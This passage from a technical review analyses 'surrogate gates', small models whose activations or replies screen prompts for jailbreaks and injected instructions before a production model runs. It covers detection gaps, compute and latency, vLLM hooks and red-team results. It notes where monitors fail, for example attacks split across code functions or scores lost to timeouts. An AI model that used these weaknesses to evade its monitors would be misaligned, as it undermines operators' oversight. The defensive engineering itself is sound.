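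These error rates are very low, but zero false alarms in 295 harmless inputs is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of about 1%. The labels also describe only the input. GitHub Next did not run an agent on the documents to see which would have changed its behaviour, so Canary is closer to an accurate text classifier than to a stand-in for the agent.

Unlike reading a surrogate's activations, reading its output works with models available only through another company's interface, and a human reviewer can read the reply that caused a block. It also needs no probe, so an operator can start with an existing safety classifier. But the surrogate has to generate text, sometimes many times, while a probe needs only the prefill. In Cai and colleagues' gate, the classifier that reads the replies is about 60 times the size of the draft model, so it probably accounts for much of the computation.

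An important advantage of using a probe on the surrogate's activations to predict compliance is that engineers can train it on the production model's responses. Suppose the surrogate answers every request phrased as fiction, while the production model refuses most of them. The surrogate's replies would look unsafe each time, but a probe could learn that such prompts usually fail against the production model. Ashuach and colleagues trained their outside probes this way, but to predict correct answers rather than compliance.

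Neither Cai and colleagues nor GitHub Next compared their gate with a probe on the same surrogates, so it isn't clear which approach detects more. Oldfield and colleagues' results suggest that asking a model about its own behaviour is a poor substitute for training a monitor. On the same conversations, direct questions gave an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.80, while trained monitors reached 0.96 to 0.98.

### The capability gap

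A surrogate can fail because it is less capable than the production model. As in the earlier cipher example, no probe can recover information that the surrogate never computed. Reading its replies doesn't help either, because they will be irrelevant or incoherent.

Cai and colleagues count the surrogate's refusals as warnings. This catches harmful prompts that the surrogate refuses, even if the production model would have answered them. The harmful prompts it misses are those to which the surrogate gives a harmless answer, including any it misinterprets.

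The gap can also cause false alarms. Oldfield and colleagues could not run their code-review task on the two larger models because these almost always accepted the changes or almost always rejected them, whatever the injected instruction said. They suggest that larger models may be better at recognizing and ignoring such instructions. If so, a document could redirect a smaller surrogate but not the production model, and the gate would flag an attack that was going to fail.

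Size does not reliably indicate how serious the gap is. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters predicted a 32-billion-parameter model's quiz mistakes well, probably because all of them could read the questions. In Cai and colleagues' study, jailbreaks transferred much less to SmolLM2-360M than to the smaller OPT-125M. But size clearly mattered for the injected tool results in Fomin's tests.

A gate could send any prompt to which the surrogate assigns very low probability to a slower check. This would catch some text that the surrogate can't read, but also harmless messages in rare languages or unusual file formats. Detection rates can also fall when attackers adapt their prompts to the gate.

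Operators can run harmful prompts through their own surrogate and production models, then compare the gate's overall detection rate with its rate on the prompts that the production model answers. Suppose the gate blocks 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and the production model would comply with 50 of the 1,000. If the gate blocks only 30 of those 50, it detects 90% of the harmful prompts overall but 60% of those that would have succeeded, and the production model answers the other 20.

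## Latency and cost in serving systems

A surrogate gate adds a second prefill to every prompt, including the harmless ones that make up nearly all traffic. The added computation depends mostly on the sizes of the two models, because the probe needs very little.

### Operations per prompt

To process one token, a model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight, so

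prefill operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a production model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. A surrogate with 8 billion needs 1.6 × 10¹³, or about 11% as many. If the surrogate can stop at its middle layer, its share falls to about 6%. (Zenity's classifier couldn't stop there, because it reads the final layer.)

Reading and scoring the activations adds little time to the prefill. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that collecting the last token's activations from every layer and applying a linear probe took 0.35 to 0.69 milliseconds on six models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. A typical prefill takes 10 to 100 milliseconds.

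The formula needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. An 8-billion-parameter surrogate that uses all its weights would need more than twice as much arithmetic as this production model, despite being about a quarter of its size.

The formula also leaves out comparisons between tokens in attention, which grow with the square of the prompt's length. For Llama 3.1 8B, these take about 2 × 32 layers × 4,096 × tokens² operations. They add less than 2% to the total at 1,000 tokens but more than double it at 100,000. Attention makes up a smaller share of the computation in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, so at 100,000 tokens the surrogate's computation rises from 11% to about 16% of the larger model's.

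A gate saves computation when it blocks a prompt before the production model starts. With these two models, it would have to block more than 11% of all prompts to save as much prefill computation as it uses. Counting the replies that the production model doesn't have to generate lowers this threshold, to about 6% if replies are as long as prompts, but ordinary services block far fewer prompts than that.

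### Quantized copies save memory, not arithmetic

The quantized proxy in HiddenLayer's patent is one of the most compute-intensive surrogates. Storing a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight instead of 16 reduces the storage for its weights from 140 gigabytes to 35, but the quantized copy still has 70 billion weights and needs another 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations for the same prompt. Running it roughly doubles the total prefill computation, or increases it by half if the copy stops at the middle layer.

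An operation usually takes about as long with 4-bit weights as with 16-bit weights, because many 4-bit schemes convert the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying. The main benefit of these schemes is that the GPU reads less data from memory. How much time this saves depends on how many tokens the GPU processes each time it reads a weight.

A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token, so each token requires one operation per byte of weights. An Nvidia A100, a common data-centre GPU, can do roughly 150 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. When generating a reply for one user, it processes one token at a time and spends most of its time reading weights from memory, so 4-bit weights make generation much faster. But during prefill of a 1,000-token prompt, it does about 1,000 operations for every byte it reads, so arithmetic is the bottleneck and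 reading fewer bytes saves little time.

Prefill can speed up if engineers also round the activations, as QuaRot does, and the hardware can multiply low-precision numbers directly. The number of operations stays the same, but each one is faster.

A small surrogate needs much less memory than a copy of a large model, but it can still add substantially to the memory needed to serve a small production model. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared two ways of screening prompts for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Peak GPU memory rose to 22.8 gigabytes when Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, screened the prompts first. Probes on the production model's own activations needed 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes in total. The difference of about 16 gigabytes is the size of 8 billion weights stored at 16 bits each.

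### Running the two models in sequence or together

A surrogate can increase latency by a much larger percentage than it increases arithmetic, because the production model usually runs on more GPUs. At half its peak speed, or about 1.56 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one A100 would take 0.10 seconds to run the 8-billion-parameter surrogate on 1,000 tokens. Eight A100s, at the same speed per GPU, would take 0.11 seconds to run the 70-billion-parameter production model on the same tokens. Running the surrogate first would nearly double the wait for the first token, even though it adds only 11% to the arithmetic.

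The operator can avoid most of this delay by starting both models at once and withholding the answer until the surrogate's score arrives.

| | Surrogate first | Both at once, answer withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 0.21 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| Production computation spent on a blocked prompt | None | The prefill, plus any tokens written before the score arrives |
| Prompts that reach the production model | Only those that pass | All |

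Running the surrogate and the production model at the same time wastes little computation when few prompts are blocked. If the gate blocks 1% of prompts, the production model does about 1% more prefill than it would if the surrogate ran first. For an ordinary chatbot, the lower latency is probably worth the extra computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that small text classifiers need not delay the first token if they run in parallel with the main model. But the surrogate then needs its own hardware, because two models sharing a GPU slow each other down. The software also has to withhold an agent's tool calls, as well as its answer, until the surrogate finishes.

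Only the sequential arrangement prevents a blocked prompt from reaching the production model. This matters when another company runs the production model, because sending the prompt discloses its contents and may incur a charge.

In long conversations, the surrogate needs its own key–value (KV) cache. Serving software usually keeps such a cache to store attention data from earlier tokens, so that the model has to process only the new ones. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. With a cache, a model processes 10,000 tokens in total. Without one, it processes 1,000, then 2,000, and so on up to 10,000, for a total of 55,000. If only the production model has a cache, the surrogate's arithmetic rises from 11% to 63% of the production model's, even before counting attention.

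A gate that needs only prefill is still faster than screens that generate text. Cai and colleagues' draft-model gate, which generates text, took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to block an attack. *AASE* (2026) reports 33 milliseconds for its activation-based detector and 306 for Llama Guard 3. The probe took only 0.002 of the 33 milliseconds, so running the model presumably took nearly all of the time.

### How much data the hooks produce

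Hurd warned that collecting activations could produce enormous amounts of data. According to *Glass-Box Security*, he estimated about 4 megabytes for the first token of gpt-oss-20b and 10 terabytes for a full context. The residual stream accounts for only a small part of this. The model has 24 layers of width 2,880, and each number takes two bytes at 16 bits:

24 × 2,880 × 2 = 138,240 bytes per token, or about 0.14 megabytes

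That comes to about 18 gigabytes for the model's full context of 131,072 tokens. Hurd's figures are 29 times larger for the first token and about 550 times larger for the full context, so they must include much more than the residual stream.

Attention scores could explain most of the larger figure. Each attention head computes a score for every pair of tokens, and gpt-oss-20b has 64 heads per layer, with full attention in 12 of its layers. Storing those scores for a full context would take

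12 × 64 × (131,072² / 2) × 2 bytes ≈ 13 terabytes

This is close to Hurd's figure of 10 terabytes. Hooking only the residual stream at a few selected layers, as he advises, therefore removes nearly all of the data.

In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), activations from Llama 2 7B for 96 tokens, at 32 layers of width 4,096, took up 24 megabytes, or two bytes per value.

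A gate can discard the activations once it has computed the score, but keeping them takes a lot of time and storage. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) recorded activations while models wrote their answers, which slowed generation substantially. The study's stored data came to about 3 terabytes, most of it activations. An operator who may want to train new probes later could store the prompts instead and run them through the surrogate again.

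### Hooks in a batched server

Hooks are harder to use in production than in a research notebook. Serving engines such as the widely used open-source program vLLM process tokens from many requests together and change the mix at every step. The first four rows of a layer's output might belong to part of Alice's prompt, the fifth to Bob's reply and the sixth to Carol's. At the next step, Bob's token might be in the first row. A hook that always copied the last row would often score the wrong person's text.

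*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that uses vLLM's schedule to work out which request and token each row of activations belongs to. It does this at each step before the activations go to a probe, and it also works when vLLM splits a long prompt across several steps.

A simple hook can also miss part of the residual stream. In vLLM's version of Llama, each layer returns two tensors, which the next layer adds together. A hook that copies only the first tensor gets just the MLP's output, so a probe trained on the residual stream would receive the wrong input without raising an error. Undercurrent adds the two tensors first. Khatri tested this by running the same small models in vLLM and in Hugging Face Transformers, a library common in research, and the activations matched to within 0.1%.

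Undercurrent can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe runs during generation and can stop a request, so a gate that must decide before anything else happens needs this kind. An asynchronous probe receives copies of the activations through a queue and runs separately. It is better suited to logging, or to systems where other software holds back the answer until the score is ready.

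The operator can give an inline probe a time limit, such as 250 milliseconds, and choose whether a timeout stops the request or lets it continue. HiddenLayer's and Hurd's designs lack such a rule for failures. But under vLLM, waiting for one slow probe delays every request in the batch. After five failures in a row, the library also removes the time limit and waits for the probe to finish, so an operator would need a separate limit on the whole gate.

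An asynchronous probe can fall behind the model it monitors. Khatri tested one that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to produce a token. When the queue could discard data, generation kept its normal speed, but the probe processed only about half of the 1,008 activations. When the queue had to keep everything, throughput fell by 53%. Discarding data may be fine for a dashboard, but in a gate it could leave some prompts without a score.

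Khatri measured the library's overhead only with GPT-2 on a laptop processor. Eight inline probes, each a small neural network, added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the time per token. A GPU produces tokens much faster, so the same probes could take a larger share of the time. The library's vLLM version is experimental and can't use CUDA graphs, an optimization that replays a recorded sequence of GPU operations, because the replay skips Python hooks.

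### A thousand monitors at once

An operator may want separate probes for many risks, such as data theft, malware and self-harm. Spanioli and David (2026) tested how much this slows down a server in *GATEWATCH*, running 1,000 monitors at a time on Gemma-2-9B in vLLM with one A100. The monitors read Gemma's own activations, so the experiment involved no surrogate.

GateWatch monitors are small logical rules that use features from sparse autoencoders. For example, a rule might flag a text if feature A appears anywhere in it and feature B does not appear at the last token. Spanioli and David compared these rules with two versions of ordinary linear probes. The buffered version stores the activations from every layer and scores them at the end. The streamed version adds each layer's contribution to the score as soon as that layer finishes, then discards its activations.

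The table shows the server's throughput with 1,000 monitors, as a percentage of its throughput with none.

| Activations used | Linear probes, buffered | Linear probes, streamed | GateWatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, last token | 98.5% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| All 42 layers, last token | 92.3% | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| All 42 layers, many tokens | 85.1% | 95.8% | 97.1% |

Most of the buffered probes' overhead came from storing activations. Buffering the residual stream at all 42 layers reduced throughput by 7.2% before any probe ran. Averaging over tokens made this worse because the server had to keep 588 kilobytes for each request between steps, which shrank the KV cache to 76.5% of its normal capacity. Streaming needs only one running total per probe, or about 4 kilobytes for all 1,000 probes.

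Linear probes are probably a better choice than GateWatch rules for a surrogate gate that runs only a few monitors at one layer. The probes add very little computation in that setting, and their mean accuracy on 24 classification tasks, including spam and toxicity, was 83.8%, compared with 80.5% for rules of up to five logic gates. The rules are mainly useful when an operator wants many monitors or needs to see exactly why one fired.

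The throughput tests measure computational overhead, not accuracy, because many of the 1,000 rules were synthetic and most of the linear probes had random weights. The tests also included generating replies, which a surrogate does not have to do, so the percentages could differ for a gate that only runs prefill.

### Probes on the production model

The main alternative to a surrogate is a probe on the production model's own activations. It needs no second forward pass, and it can still stop a request after prefill, before the user sees any of the answer. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) measured such a probe on Ling-3.0-flash while the server handled up to 32 requests at once. Running the probe during prefill increased the time to first token by 0.86% to 2.25%. The time for each later token rose by less than 0.5%.

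A 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared linear probes with smaller models. The probes used activations from a large model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family, while the smaller models, from the same family, were fine-tuned to classify the prompt's text. The researchers trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons.

The best probes outperformed a classifier that cost 2% as much to run as the large model, but did worse than one that cost 9% as much. One of these probes scored every token, smoothed the scores with a moving average and used the highest result. It added almost no computation. A probe on the average of all tokens did worse than even the smallest classifier, which cost 0.6% as much as the large model.

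A surrogate with a linear probe may have to be larger than these figures suggest to match a probe on the production model. The small classifiers had all of their weights fine-tuned for the task, whereas in a surrogate gate only the probe is usually trained. An 8-billion-parameter surrogate for a 70-billion-parameter model is close to the 9% classifier in relative size, but it may not be as accurate.

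Another classifier was made by retraining only the large model's final layer, so it shares all the earlier layers with the original. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the large model, but added only about one extra layer of compute. None of the attacks in the test were designed to fool these detectors, so the ranking could change against an attacker who knows which one is in use.

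Later work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested a probe under much heavier attack. The probe, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In a trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. The whole system needed 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of safeguards. An early version of those safeguards had added 23% to the cost of running the model, so the new system may add less than 1%.

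Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. That is a rate of 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. No surrogate gate discussed so far has been through a comparable test.

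The system is effective partly because it monitors the reply as well as the prompt. Some attackers split a harmful question into pieces, hid them in separate functions of a program and asked the model to reassemble them. Such attacks often became detectable only once the model started to answer. A surrogate that processes only the prompt would have to detect the harmful question from its separate pieces.

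Kramár and colleagues also found that probes compare well with separate models. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and measured a weighted error rate that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Their selected probe had an error rate of 2.6%, compared with 3.7% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when those models judged the prompt's text. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as either model. Sending only uncertain cases to Flash gave a slightly lower error rate than using Flash for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

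Simpler probes performed poorly on long prompts. When attacks were hidden in prompts filled with computer code, a linear probe on activations averaged across all tokens missed 99% of them, while the selected probe missed 3%. Training directly on long prompts also worked but made training 22 times as expensive. A surrogate gate would face the same difficulty and would also have to run the surrogate on the whole prompt.

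### When a surrogate is worth the cost

An operator who runs the production model should normally start with a probe on that model, because it costs less and uses activations from the model whose behaviour matters. A surrogate makes more sense in three situations.

Sometimes the production model is available only through another company's interface, so the operator can't read its activations. Any screen the operator runs then needs its own computation, and the realistic alternative to a surrogate is a text classifier. If both have 8 billion parameters, they need about the same amount of prefill computation, so the choice should depend on which detects more attacks at an acceptable false-positive rate.

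A surrogate can also be convenient for an operator with several production models. Suppose a company uses three models from different developers and changes one of them every few months. If engineers put probes on the production models, they would need access to all three models' activations and a new probe after each change. A single surrogate can screen prompts for all three, and its probe for harmful text doesn't have to change when a production model does. Engineers could also train three probes on the surrogate's activations to predict whether each model would comply, with each probe's labels taken from one model's responses. The extra probes would take very little compute to run, but each probe's labels would go out of date when its model changed.

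Operators must screen some prompts before the production model receives them. A hospital might run a surrogate on its own computers to check a document for patient records or hidden instructions before sending it to an outside provider. This adds the surrogate's full running time to the delay of each request. The system also has to fail closed, blocking documents whenever the surrogate is down, because a document can't be recalled once it is sent.
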